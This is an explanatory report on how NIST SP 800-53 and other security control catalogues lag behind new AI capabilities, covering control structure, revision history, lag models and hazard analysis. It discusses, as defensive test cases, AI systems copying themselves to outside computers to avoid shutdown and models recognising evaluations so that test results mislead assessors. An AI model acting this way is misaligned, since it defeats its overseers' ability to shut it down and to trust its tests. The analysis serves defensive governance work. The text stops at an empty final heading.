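# How static control catalogues keep pace with newly emerging AI capabilities

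## What a control catalogue is and how it changes

A control catalogue is a published, numbered list of safeguards from which organisations choose what to put in place. Each safeguard, called a control, can be technical or organisational, and is something one person can implement and another can check. The standard example is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which practitioners call SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must apply it to their information systems, and NIST encourages state governments and private companies to consider it.

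A control catalogue stops changing when its publisher issues it, but AI developers release new models every few months, and some of these have abilities that no model had when the catalogue was written. Anyone who relies on a catalogue therefore needs to know how much protection one year's list gives against what models can do the next year, and how quickly its publisher can catch up.

NIST revises its control catalogue in response to experience, new laws, emerging threats and new technologies. It also wants the catalogue to stay stable long enough for people to use it, so it puts proposed changes through a public review that aims at consensus. These two aims conflict because consensus takes time, and the new capability is already available while the review is under way.

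### The parts of a control

CA-8, "Penetration Testing", shows how an entry works. A penetration test is an attack that an organisation commissions against its own systems to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

In the identifier CA-8, CA stands for Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring, one of the catalogue's 20 families, and 8 is the control's place in that family. NIST numbers controls in the order it adds them, not by importance, and never gives a withdrawn control's number to a new one.

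The text of CA-8 is a single sentence that requires an organisation to conduct penetration testing, with blanks for how often and on which systems or components. NIST calls these blanks organisation-defined parameters, and its companion volume SP 800-53B treats the values an organisation fills in as a permanent part of that organisation's version of the control. The blanks matter in a catalogue that has to last for years because organisations can change the values without a new edition. An agency that tests its web servers once a year could start testing its AI agents every week without any change to CA-8. However, the blanks don't specify what testers should look for.

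In the discussion, the explanatory passage under the control text, NIST describes testers who imitate the tools and techniques they expect from adversaries. It adds that testing is especially important when an organisation moves from an older technology to a newer one. NIST's example is a change of internet protocol, but a reader could easily apply the advice to AI. Doing so would be voluntary, because NIST's *User Guide* to its public comment site states that the discussion does not extend the control.

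Enhancements are numbered additions that make a control stronger or more specific, and an organisation cannot adopt one without the control it belongs to. CA-8(1) requires an independent tester. CA-8(2) adds red-team exercises, which imitate an adversary's whole campaign, including deceptive emails and phone calls. CA-8(3) covers attempts to get past a building's physical entrances, and the organisation chooses whether to announce them. The entry ends with a list of five related controls and an empty references field.

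Which of these controls an organisation must implement depends on its baseline, the subset of the catalogue that NIST prescribes for a given class of system. NIST sets three security baselines, Low, Moderate and High, according to the harm that a breach could cause. CA-8 and its first enhancement appear only in High. Red-team exercises and tests of physical entry appear in none of the three, so a control can be in the catalogue for years without anyone being required to implement it. Organisations then tailor the baseline by adding or dropping controls and recording their reasons.

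The baselines also rest on assumptions that NIST states explicitly. NIST assumes, for example, that systems are general-purpose and connected to a network, but not that an organisation has insider threats. An organisation that does have them should expect to add controls. In 2020, NIST had little reason to settle whether an AI agent with its own login counts as an insider.

The last part, the assessment procedure, is in a third volume, SP 800-53A, which gives assessors a method to verify that controls are in place and achieve what they should. revolveruk30's *800-53a*, a set of online notes, reproduces the volume's three methods: examining documents, interviewing people, and testing mechanisms and activities. ATO Pathways' *ca-08_odp.01* shows one item for CA-8, which requires only that the organisation has defined a testing frequency, so a frequency of once every ten years would meet that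 item taken alone.

NIST describes the controls in Revision 5, the current edition, as outcome-based, but it means only that the text no longer names the party who must act. Schellman's *Understanding NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-53* (2022), a guide by an audit firm, gives the example of a control on user identity that used to begin "The information system uniquely identifies" and now begins "Uniquely identify". In the fuller sense, an outcome-based requirement states the result to achieve and leaves the means open, whereas CA-8 prescribes an activity. An outcome-based version of CA-8 might require that an attacker of a stated skill cannot get in within a stated time. That requirement would grow more demanding as attackers' tools improved, without being rewritten.

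### Overlays and profiles

An overlay is a document that selects, adapts or adds controls for one technology or use without changing the catalogue. It can fill in parameters, explain what a control means for a certain kind of system, or remove controls. Under NIST's definition, the result may be stricter or looser than the baseline. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, any community with a shared interest can write an overlay. Similarly, a profile selects and ranks a risk framework's goals for one sector or technology. NIST is preparing a Cyber AI Profile for its Cybersecurity Framework.

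NIST is also writing overlays for AI, though by January 2026 it had produced only an annotated outline of one. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* proposes five use cases, including single AI agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems. Its stated focus is the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. These are traditional concerns of computer security, and they are better suited to protecting an AI system than to protecting people from one.

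On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", so on 20 October NIST renamed the overlay project, previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines that outdo the best human minds, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that legal definitions stay unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one. NIST has left its earlier publications as they were, and Giella found both terms on the same agency web pages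 in December. Readers of US documents can therefore take "SI" to mean AI, and may find the overlay project under either name.

Programmes that adopt a catalogue can add further rules of their own. FedRAMP, for example, is the programme through which the US government authorises cloud services. Its *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* reprints the text of CA-8, leaves both blanks open, and adds that penetration testing falls under FedRAMP's own rules for finding and handling vulnerabilities. FedRAMP can presumably change those rules without waiting for NIST to revise CA-8.

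### Four kinds of document

SP 800-53 is a security catalogue. It applies to AI systems because they are information systems, whether or not a given control was written with AI in mind.

AI control catalogues have the same form but cover only AI. One is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, which matches entries across many catalogues, pairs CA-8 with three entries in the Alliance's general cloud catalogue and six in its AI catalogue.

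A risk framework sets out how to find, assess and treat risks, with or without a list of controls. The best-known one for AI, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, leaves most of the choice of safeguards to the organisation using it, so a missing safeguard is much harder to identify there than in a catalogue.

Company safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are AI developers' own policies. They tie safeguards to what a model can do, usually through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A company can change its policy on its own, with no comment period. It can loosen the policy as quickly as it can tighten it, which is a reason not to judge any of these documents by speed of revision alone.

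### The life of a revision

A change starts when someone notices a need. Anyone can propose a new control for SP 800-53, or a change to an existing one, through the comment site, where the form has a field for the gap or threat the change would address. An executive order can also prompt a revision, as it did with Release 5.2.0, a small 2025 revision about software updates.

NIST staff review a proposal, edit it and publish it as a "candidate", normally open to public comment for 30 to 90 days. After working through the comments, they post the planned text as "awaiting release" so that organisations can begin to prepare, and then issue it. The pace varies a lot. The log on NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), which is still updated, shows that Release 5.2.0 went from draft to issue in 36 days, with two weeks for comments. Revision 5, a full revision, took six months just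 to get from its March 2020 draft to the final text.

Release 5.2.0 was a patch release, a small revision between full ones. NIST (2023) defined patch releases as minor changes that do not affect technical content and usually need no public comment. However, NIST proposed one new control and three enhancements for a patch release in the same document, so the label does not reliably show how much has changed.

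After a new edition is published, organisations still have to adopt it, and many wait for whoever oversees them to do so first. Schellman reported that in April 2022, a year and a half after Revision 5 came out, FedRAMP was still on the third of four steps in its move to that edition. Assessors also need new procedures. NIST withdrew the old set, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), only in January 2023, a year after publishing the replacement.

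### Revision lag and coverage

Revision lag is the time from a capability's first demonstration to a control for it being in force. Both dates take some judgement. A developer may see an ability in its laboratory months before anyone outside does, and a demonstration with a good deal of human help may or may not count. A control can also be published without being in force. If NIST published a perfect control for a new AI capability tomorrow but left it out of every baseline, as it did with red-team exercises, the lag would continue for every organisation that had not chosen the control itself. Publication dates are much easier to find than adoption dates, so a lag measured only to publication is best read as a minimum.

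Sometimes there is no lag to measure, because an older control already deals with the new capability. Coverage is the measure for that. It is the share of a stated set of threats that at least one control in a list addresses:

coverage = threats that at least one control addresses ÷ all threats in the set

Suppose a list addresses 90 of the 100 threats known when it was written, or 90 per cent. Researchers then describe 20 more that it does not address. Coverage drops to 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent, although the list has not changed.

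A coverage figure therefore means little without the set of threats it was measured against. It also depends on what counts as addressing a threat. Mappings such as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8 Mappings* are useful for matching controls to known attack techniques, but NIST cautions that mappings between its catalogue and other frameworks give only a general indication of coverage and can be subjective. Control titles are an even less reliable guide. Someone who searched SP 800-53 for a safeguard against AI systems that copy themselves would find AU-13(3), "Unauthorized Replication of Information", but that control concerns outsiders who copy an organisation's information, and NIST includes it in no baseline.

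### Two capabilities as test cases

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running without human help. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the very large set of numbers that makes up a trained model), find a machine powerful enough to run them, and start the copy. It would then have to keep the copy running after the machine's owner noticed it or the bill came due. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, and security catalogues have controls against them. Unlike a worm, which follows a fixed script, a capable model can try another route when one fails. It is not obvious in advance whether that difference calls for new controls or only stricter use of old ones.

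Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Tests of people raise the same concern. CA-8(3) lets an organisation choose between announced and unannounced attempts to break into its buildings, presumably because guards are more careful when they expect a test. A model, however, can recognise even an unannounced test if something in the task gives it away.

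These two capabilities affect a catalogue differently. Autonomous replication is a new ability that belongs in the set of threats, and one can look up whether any control addresses it and when that control was added. Evaluation awareness can make test results unreliable without changing the catalogue's coverage. An organisation may have adopted a listed control, and an assessor may have recorded a pass, when the model had recognised the test and behaved accordingly. A publisher can respond to replication by adding an entry, but evaluation awareness would require it to reconsider how assessors check existing entries, wherever the check consists of observing a model's behaviour.

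## Theoretical arguments on why a fixed list of controls falls behind

The theoretical arguments that a fixed list of controls must fall behind come mostly from computer security, cybernetics, economics and law, and most predate modern AI. Some concern what a list can contain, and others how long a publisher takes to change it. None is decisive, because each depends on a condition that holds for only some controls.

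### Enumerating badness

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), Marcus Ranum, who designed early firewalls, criticised "enumerating badness", the practice of listing every known bad thing and blocking whatever is on the list. When there were only 15 well-known ways into a network, a defender could examine and block each one. By 2005, a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and some analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer. He argued that if he listed those and let nothing else run, the length of the threat list would no longer matter.

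Ranum attributes the growing list to a policy he calls default permit, which allows anything that nobody has forbidden. He recommends the opposite, default deny. On an online banking project, his client wanted to divert known attacks to a dead end, but Ranum persuaded the client to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses. He reports that the site has held up well, but this is a consultant's account of his own work on a single site.

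Ranum's argument is about lists of bad things, whereas a control catalogue lists safeguards, so the argument does not carry over directly. Some controls already deny by default. In SP 800-53, AC-6, "Least Privilege", gives users and programs only the access their tasks require, and CM-7(5) allows only software on an approved list. Such general controls can stop threats that nobody had described when NIST wrote the controls. For example, an AI agent with no route to outside computers cannot copy itself to one unless it first defeats the block, even if the person who closed the route had never heard of autonomous replication. Ranum's argument applies more strongly to controls that each address one particular attack.

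General controls are harder to apply to AI agents than to ordinary programs. Ranum's list of permitted programs is short because each program does a fairly fixed set of things. An agent would be a single entry on that list, and permitting it means permitting whatever it can do. The organisation has to list permitted actions instead, such as which commands the agent may run and which outside addresses it may contact. That list is longer, and it changes with the agent's tasks. A useful agent may need a cloud account, which a model would also need to start a copy of itself elsewhere.

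Ranum anticipated the complaint that a large company's network is too complicated for anyone to list everything on it. He replied that a technology chief without even a vague idea of what is running cannot plan for capacity or disasters either. That may be true, but an approved list has to be exact. In *Hacking*, a reply on a security mailing list, Cruz (2005) agreed with Ranum about default permit but saw a bigger problem in that most security decisions are binary, such as whether an application may run with full privileges. A yes-or-no decision is often too crude for an agent that needs some access to many things.

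Default deny is no help against evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test has not taken any action that an organisation could refuse.

Ranum also criticises "penetrate and patch", the habit of finding holes and fixing them one at a time. If it worked, he argues, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of two or three a month. A publisher that added one control after each newly demonstrated capability might make just as little progress. The comparison is imperfect because a well-written control can close a whole class of holes, whereas a patch usually closes one.

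### Requisite variety

The law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), limits what any regulator can achieve with a given number of responses. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated it in the 1950s and discussed what it means for complex systems in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (reprinted 1991).

Variety here is the number of different states that something can be in, often measured as a logarithm. Suppose a regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances. Ashby's law assumes that the two outcomes will then differ, so at least one of them misses the goal. To hold the outcome perfectly steady, the regulator therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives a more general form:

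V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of responses. K is buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without an active response. With 64 possible disturbances (6 bits), 8 responses (3 bits) and no buffering, at least 3 bits of variety remain, which means at least 8 different outcomes. If the disturbances double to 128 and the responses stay the same, the minimum rises to 16 outcomes. New AI capabilities would add disturbances in this way, and a fixed list of controls would add no responses.

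People often cite a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, in which a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn reject this version because it ignores K, the buffering term. They give the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in quite complex surroundings. Least privilege is a form of buffering. If a machine has no outside connection, every attempt to send data out fails, and the defender does not have to tell the attempts apart.

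It is also unclear how many different disturbances a capable model can cause, or how many of them call for different responses. The number of entries in a catalogue is a poor measure of the regulator's variety, V(R), because the regulator is the organisation, not the document. For example, a control that requires an incident response team is a single entry, but the team can improvise a great many responses. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) describes applications of the law to human institutions as arguably "more art than science". For catalogues, the law supports only the conclusion that an organisation that does nothing beyond what its list prescribes will eventually meet disturbances for which it has no suitable response, unless buffering absorbs them.

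### Deriving controls from losses

People can build a list of controls from the outcomes they want to avoid, rather than from known threats. In hazard analysis, engineers start from such outcomes and work back to the safeguards. One method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed and which engineers use in aviation, rail, the car industry and other fields. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real systems.

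The analyst first lists losses, which are harms that stakeholders find unacceptable. The analyst then lists hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and inverts each hazard to get a constraint (Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*). VTT, a Finnish research centre, suggests "safety goals" as another name for these constraints.

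For autonomous replication, the loss might be that a developer can no longer shut down its own model. The hazard would be a copy running on a computer that the developer does not control, and the constraint would be that no copy may run on such a computer. The constraint applies however the copy got there, so it does not go out of date when a model finds a new way to copy itself.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to which parts of the system and what feedback comes back. Each command can become unsafe in four ways:

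- Nobody gives it when it is needed.
- Someone gives it when it causes a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) turns unsafe commands into requirements with blanks to fill in, such as a requirement that a controller shall provide a command within a set number of seconds of some event. For replication, one might be that operators shall revoke an agent's cloud credentials within ten minutes of an alarm. In the last step, the analyst works out the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command.

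Those scenarios need not involve a broken part. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a later set of slides, includes a case in which the software worked as designed and the trouble came from an unplanned interaction among components. Thomas also explains that a controller acts on a process model, a picture of the system that it forms partly from feedback, and can issue the wrong command if that picture is wrong.

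That idea is useful for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Before anyone had seen a model do this, an analyst could have considered what would follow if test results falsely reassured a developer about its model. One possible constraint is that developers may not base a release decision on a single kind of test. The analyst could have proposed this without knowing why the results might mislead, but it is hard to choose a second kind of test that avoids the same problem without knowing its cause.

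STPA starts from a list of losses and hazards that it cannot supply itself. Mylius's demonstration takes its hazards from a threat model that it assumes someone has already developed. STPA therefore still requires some enumeration, but of hazards rather than attacks. This is an improvement, since a list of hazards is usually shorter and changes more slowly. However, STPA will not produce a constraint for a loss that nobody has thought of.

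*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes three case studies in which researchers applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to AI systems. They found that STPA could detect potential sources of harm in both development and operation, but they also had to deal with opaque systems, complex outputs and uncertain capabilities. Uncertain capabilities look like the most serious of these problems for a list of controls meant to last, because the analyst's diagram of the control structure covers only connections that exist or that someone expects. If an agent opens a new account for itself, it creates a connection missing from the diagram.

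Some evidence suggests that the effort is worthwhile. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Because that judgement was made in hindsight and concerned the reliability of a service, it is weak evidence on whether the method would anticipate a new AI capability.

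### Specifying in advance or judging afterwards

A constraint such as "no copy may run on a computer the developer does not control" is broad, and someone eventually has to decide what satisfies it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, distinguishes rules from standards by when that decision is made. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or other adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what people did. (Standards here does not mean technical standards from bodies such as NIST.) Rules typically cost more to create, whereas standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply.

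A detailed rule saves time overall only if people apply it often enough. If it takes F more hours to write than a vague standard and saves s hours each time someone applies it, it saves time overall once it has been applied more than F/s times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed control takes 1,000 more hours to write than a vague one and saves 10 hours per assessment. It breaks even after 100 assessments, which takes two years at 50 assessments a year. If a new AI capability makes the control obsolete after one year, the vague version would have taken less time overall.

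One advantage of catalogues is that they are easy to audit. An assessor can quickly check whether an agency has set a frequency for penetration tests. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. A requirement for "adequate testing" would leave the assessor to decide what counts as adequate for a new model. If nobody knows, a vague standard only moves the problem from the publisher to the assessor.

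Kaplow also distinguishes when a requirement is set from how detailed it is, because a rule fixed in advance can be simple or complex. CA-8 is fixed in advance but lets testers choose their methods, so it should go out of date more slowly than a list of test procedures.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply a similar trade-off to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Their "principles" are roughly what Kaplow calls standards. They recommend that governments start mostly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, while regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. They also say that governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise, and that the approach should become more rule-based as good practices emerge.

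The right level of detail varies between requirements. Schuett and colleagues think that duties to report information can already be quite specific. They think security controls can be moderately specific, because national security experts know a great deal about defending against skilled attackers, but attacks specific to AI are less well understood. Requirements to evaluate models should stay abstract for now, since the methods are new and change quickly. On this view, a catalogue could cover the network and credential security relevant to replication in some detail, but prescribing a test procedure meant to defeat evaluation awareness would be premature.

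The argument depends heavily on the assumption that regulators can assess a developer's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. This is plausible for network security, where an assessor can inspect the configuration. It is more doubtful for evaluation awareness, because the assessor may have only the same misleading test results as the developer.

Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich, and they limit their proposal to these companies. SP 800-53 has a much wider range of users, and some of them may need to be told what to do.

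US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles. The shift began in the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, initially had more expertise than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology first.

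A broader requirement may be no harder to evade. Schuett and colleagues mention the Volkswagen diesel scandal as an example of a company gaming rules. The legal limit on emissions stated an outcome, but regulators checked it with a predictable laboratory test. The cars' software detected the test and reduced emissions during it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

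### The pacing problem and a model of revision lag

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for when technology develops at an accelerating rate and legislation, regulation and court decisions do not keep up. Some oversight becomes obsolete, and some new technologies have no meaningful oversight. Society can then either slow the technology or make the law adapt faster. Scholars were already discussing broader requirements as a remedy well before frontier AI. For example, a book on the pacing problem edited by Gary Marchant and others includes the chapter *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (Marchant and Carter, 2011).

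We can conclude little about catalogues from the pacing problem in this general form, because a publisher can revise a list without waiting for a legislature, and a broad control may need no revision. It is more useful to ask how long a necessary revision takes and how many capabilities arrive in the meantime. A simple model shows how these two quantities are related. Its inputs are invented for illustration and are not estimates of any publisher's real revision intervals.

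Suppose a publisher starts work on a new edition every T months and takes d months to draft and issue it, and organisations take another a months to adopt it. A capability that appears at a random time waits half a cycle on average before work on the next edition starts. The average revision lag is therefore:

mean lag = T/2 + d + a

If a catalogue is revised every five years, and each revision takes a year to draft and a year to adopt, the mean lag between a capability appearing and controls for it being in place is 30 + 12 + 12 = 54 months, where 30 months is the average time until the next revision starts. The lag is 24 months for a capability that appears just before drafting starts and 84 months for one that appears just after. With a six-month cycle, six weeks of drafting and three months of adoption, the mean lag is 3 + 1.5 + 3 = 7.5 months.

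Little's law, a result from queueing theory, can be used to convert this delay into a backlog. It states that the average number of items waiting equals their average arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. Suppose that a capability needing a new control appears every six months on average. The five-year cycle, with an average wait of 54 months, then leaves an average of 54 ÷ 6 = 9 capabilities uncovered at any time. The six-month cycle, with an average wait of 7.5 months, leaves 7.5 ÷ 6 = 1.25.

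| Cycle, T (months) | Drafting, d (months) | Adoption, a (months) | Mean lag (months) | Average number uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 12 | 54 | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 27 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 12 | 16.5 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 0.83 |

If drafting and adoption each take a year, shortening the revision cycle from five years to one cuts the average lag by 24 months. Shortening it again to six months cuts only 3 more, and the publisher would need to have two editions in draft at once. No cycle can bring the lag below the 24 months that drafting and adoption take. Taking a month off adoption reduces the average lag by a full month, twice as much as taking a month off the cycle. When organisations take a year to adopt each edition, a publisher should therefore try to speed up adoption before it shortens the cycle any further.

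Very frequent editions could backfire if organisations start to skip some. An organisation that adopts only every third edition under the six-month cycle updates every 18 months, so its mean lag rises from 7.5 to 13.5 months.

The rate at which new capabilities arrive affects the backlog as much as the lag does. If technology sped up so that four capabilities a year needed new controls, the backlogs would double to 18 and 2.5, even though the publisher was no slower than before. General controls such as least privilege reduce the backlog. If they already covered half of the new capabilities, the backlog under the five-year cycle would fall from 9 to 4.5. With drafting and adoption times unchanged, the publisher would have to revise the catalogue ten times as often to get the same reduction.

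The model optimistically assumes that the publisher notices every capability at once and that the next edition contains a control that works. It also gives every capability the same weight, though an ability to self-replicate that no control covers could matter more than several minor capabilities. And it counts a capability as covered as soon as organisations have adopted the control, which may be wrong where evaluation awareness makes the assessment unreliable.

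## Revision records of security control catalogues

The lag model used invented intervals, but real ones are available because the publishers of security catalogues date their editions and usually log what they changed. For SP 800-53, the record goes back more than 20 years.

A change log records when a control's text was issued, but not when organisations adopted the control or whether it stopped an attack. NIST issued Revision 5 on 23 September 2020. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) followed on 29 October, and the assessment procedures on 25 January 2022, according to NIST's *News and Updates*. FedRAMP, the cloud authorisation programme, didn't publish its matching baselines until 30 May 2023, so a cloud provider could be 32 months behind the text without breaking any FedRAMP rule.

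The number of logged changes is no better a measure, because the changes can be minor. *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems* (Ross, Katzke and colleagues, 2005), the first edition of SP 800-53, logged about 50 corrections within four months of publication. One of the more substantial corrections replaced "electronic" with "digital" in two controls on storage media.

### SP 800-53 from 2005 to 2026

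Ross and his co-authors aimed to promote "a dynamic, extensible catalog" that would meet changing requirements and technologies. Ross, Katzke and colleagues (2006) issued Revision 1 after 22 months. NIST's *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2009) dates the next two revisions to December 2007 and August 2009. The table omits errata and counts intervals in calendar months.

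| Edition | Issued | Months since previous | Size or change | Main reason or focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | February 2005 | | 17 families | Federal security law of 2002 |
| Revision 1 | December 2006 | 22 | 17 families | New mandatory minimum requirements for agencies |
| Revision 2 | December 2007 | 12 | 171 controls | Industrial control systems |
| Revision 3 | August 2009 | 20 | 198 controls (34 added, 7 withdrawn) | One catalogue for civilian, defence and intelligence agencies |
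| Revision 4 | 30 April 2013 | 44 | 295 controls and enhancements added, about 100 withdrawn | More frequent and skilled attacks; cloud, mobile, supply chains |
| Revision 5 | 23 September 2020 | 89 | 298 controls in use | Merging security and privacy controls; supply chains; recent attack data |
| Release 5.1.1 | 7 November 2023 | 38 | 1 control and 3 enhancements added | Gap in identity and access controls |
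| Release 5.2.0 | 27 August 2025 | 21 | 1 control and 2 enhancements added | Executive Order 14306 |

The catalogue sizes come from different sources and are not fully comparable. The Revision 3 figures are from *Initial observations on Revision 3 of SP800-53*, a consultancy's commentary, and the Revision 4 figures are from *Summary of NIST SP 800-53 Revision 4* (Dempsey, Witte and Rike, 2014). A federal document on omb.report gives 322 controls for Revision 5, but that total includes 24 withdrawn controls, leaving 298.

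ComplianceForge's *How many controls are in NIST 800-53?*, a vendor's page, counts 1,189 entries in Revision 5, including enhancements. The two later releases added seven, bringing the total to 1,196. *AppSec Core* (2026), a paper on secure software design, used the same total in November 2026. It set aside 327 of the entries as irrelevant to its model, mostly because they concern the organisation, its buildings or its staff. Such entries probably age slowly however AI develops.

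The matching totals suggest that NIST has added nothing since August 2025, and its own pages support this. In November 2026, the newest note on the catalogue's publication page was still the one about the August 2025 release. A NIST (2026) bulletin on connected devices, dated 31 August, also cites 5.2.0 as the edition to align with. By early December 2026, the catalogue had gone 15 months without a release and more than six years without a full revision.

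The gaps between full revisions grew from one or two years to more than seven. Suppose that a new threat had appeared at a random moment between February 2005 and September 2020. Half the average gap is about 19 months, but the average wait for the next edition would have been longer, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one:

(22² + 12² + 20² + 44² + 89²) ÷ (2 × 187) ≈ 29 months

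Drafting slowed down too. NIST's *DRAFT Special Publication 800-53 Revision 4* (2012) came out in February 2012 after a year's work, and the final text took another 14 months. The history of Revision 5 in NIST (2020) begins in February 2016 and includes drafts in August 2017 and March 2020, so that edition took at least 55 months. Part of the reason is that NIST did much more than add controls. NIST's *The Next Generation Security and Privacy Controls* calls Revision 5 "a complete renovation", which reworded the controls throughout and moved the baselines into a separate volume. When a publisher holds structural changes and new safeguards for the same edition, the safeguards have to wait for the restructuring.

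None of NIST's announcements of these editions gives AI as a reason. NIST has put its work on AI into separate overlays instead.

### Release 5.1.1

In 2023, after intruders broke into US government email, NIST tried a faster revision method. When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a token, which is data that other systems accept as proof of the person's identity. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts.

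According to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, the attackers used a forged token to enter the email accounts of 25 organisations on 15 May 2023. Microsoft began investigating on 16 June, when a customer complained. One victim was Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes NIST.

Victoria Yan Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the catalogue, told Federal News Network that NIST had identified a gap in it and that the vulnerability was severe enough to require immediate action. She said NIST would not single out a vendor or incident. Staff revising NIST's digital identity guidelines had also pointed out the gap.

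NIST (2023) published a draft with one control and two enhancements on 17 October, accepted comments for two weeks, and issued the release with a third enhancement on 7 November. CSF Tools' *IA-13* reproduces the released control, which requires organisations to manage the identities and access rights of users, devices and "non-person entities" through identity providers and authorisation servers. The enhancements cover protecting signing keys, verifying a token's source before accepting it, and limiting how long a token works and for what purpose.

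| Starting point | Days to issue on 7 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Intrusion, 15 May | 176 |
| Customer's complaint, 16 June | 144 |
| Public draft, 17 October | 21 |

Of the 144 days after the complaint, 123 passed before NIST published a draft, and public consultation took only 14. A shorter comment period would therefore have saved very little time. Some of the 123 days were spent establishing what had happened, which no publisher can skip.

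NIST wrote IA-13, an urgent control, in less than five months but left it out of its baselines, and three years later none of them requires it. Pillitteri described the control as good advice that organisations did not have to follow. NIST (2023) also let existing users put off the whole release that added IA-13 until Release 6.0.0, which NIST has still not issued.

IA-13 also applies to more than the event that prompted it. An AI agent with its own login is a non-person entity, so an organisation that has adopted IA-13 already has a reason to manage the agent's credentials centrally. Tokens that expire quickly and work for only one service would be less useful to a model trying to rent a computer for a copy of itself.

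### Release 5.2.0

The next release began with an order of 16 January 2025, in which President Biden gave NIST 90 days to add guidance on deploying software patches and updates securely and reliably (GovInfo). NIST missed that deadline. President Trump set a new one of 2 September in Executive Order 14306 (Federal Register, 2025), dated 6 June 2025 (NIST, *Executive Order 14306*).

NIST released draft controls on 22 July. *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment* (2025) lists two new enhancements, a change to an existing one and six changes to discussion passages, with comments due by 5 August. NIST previewed the final text on 22 August and issued it on 27 August, six days early.

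The release has three new entries:

- SA-15(13), "Logging Syntax", calls for a defined electronic format for recording security events, so that teams can reconstruct an incident faster and automate part of the work.
- SI-02(07), "Root Cause Analysis", calls for a review after an update fails, and for a plan to fix the cause.
- SA-24, "Design for Cyber Resiliency", calls for systems that can keep their critical functions going during an attack and recover afterwards.

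NIST describes all three as entirely new controls, though the first two are enhancements. SA-24 seems to have been added late, since the July announcement mentions no new control. If so, both releases grew between draft and publication, and a two-week comment period was enough to change the text.

The time NIST took depends on the starting point. The release came 82 days after Trump's order and 223 days after Biden's. The time could also be counted from 19 July 2024, 404 days before the release, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. NIST does not name the incident, but Pillitteri said that one aim was to reduce the risk of a patch having unintended consequences.

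Pillitteri said the new process was part of an effort to issue standards "at the pace of technology". NIST has shown that it can draft, consult on and publish a narrow text within three months when the president sets a deadline. This is weaker evidence that it could respond as quickly to a new AI capability, because there may be no order to write a control and experts may disagree about what the control should require. The release also made nothing compulsory, since NIST (2025) left the contents of the baselines unchanged.

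### ISO/IEC 27002, PCI DSS and the CIS Controls

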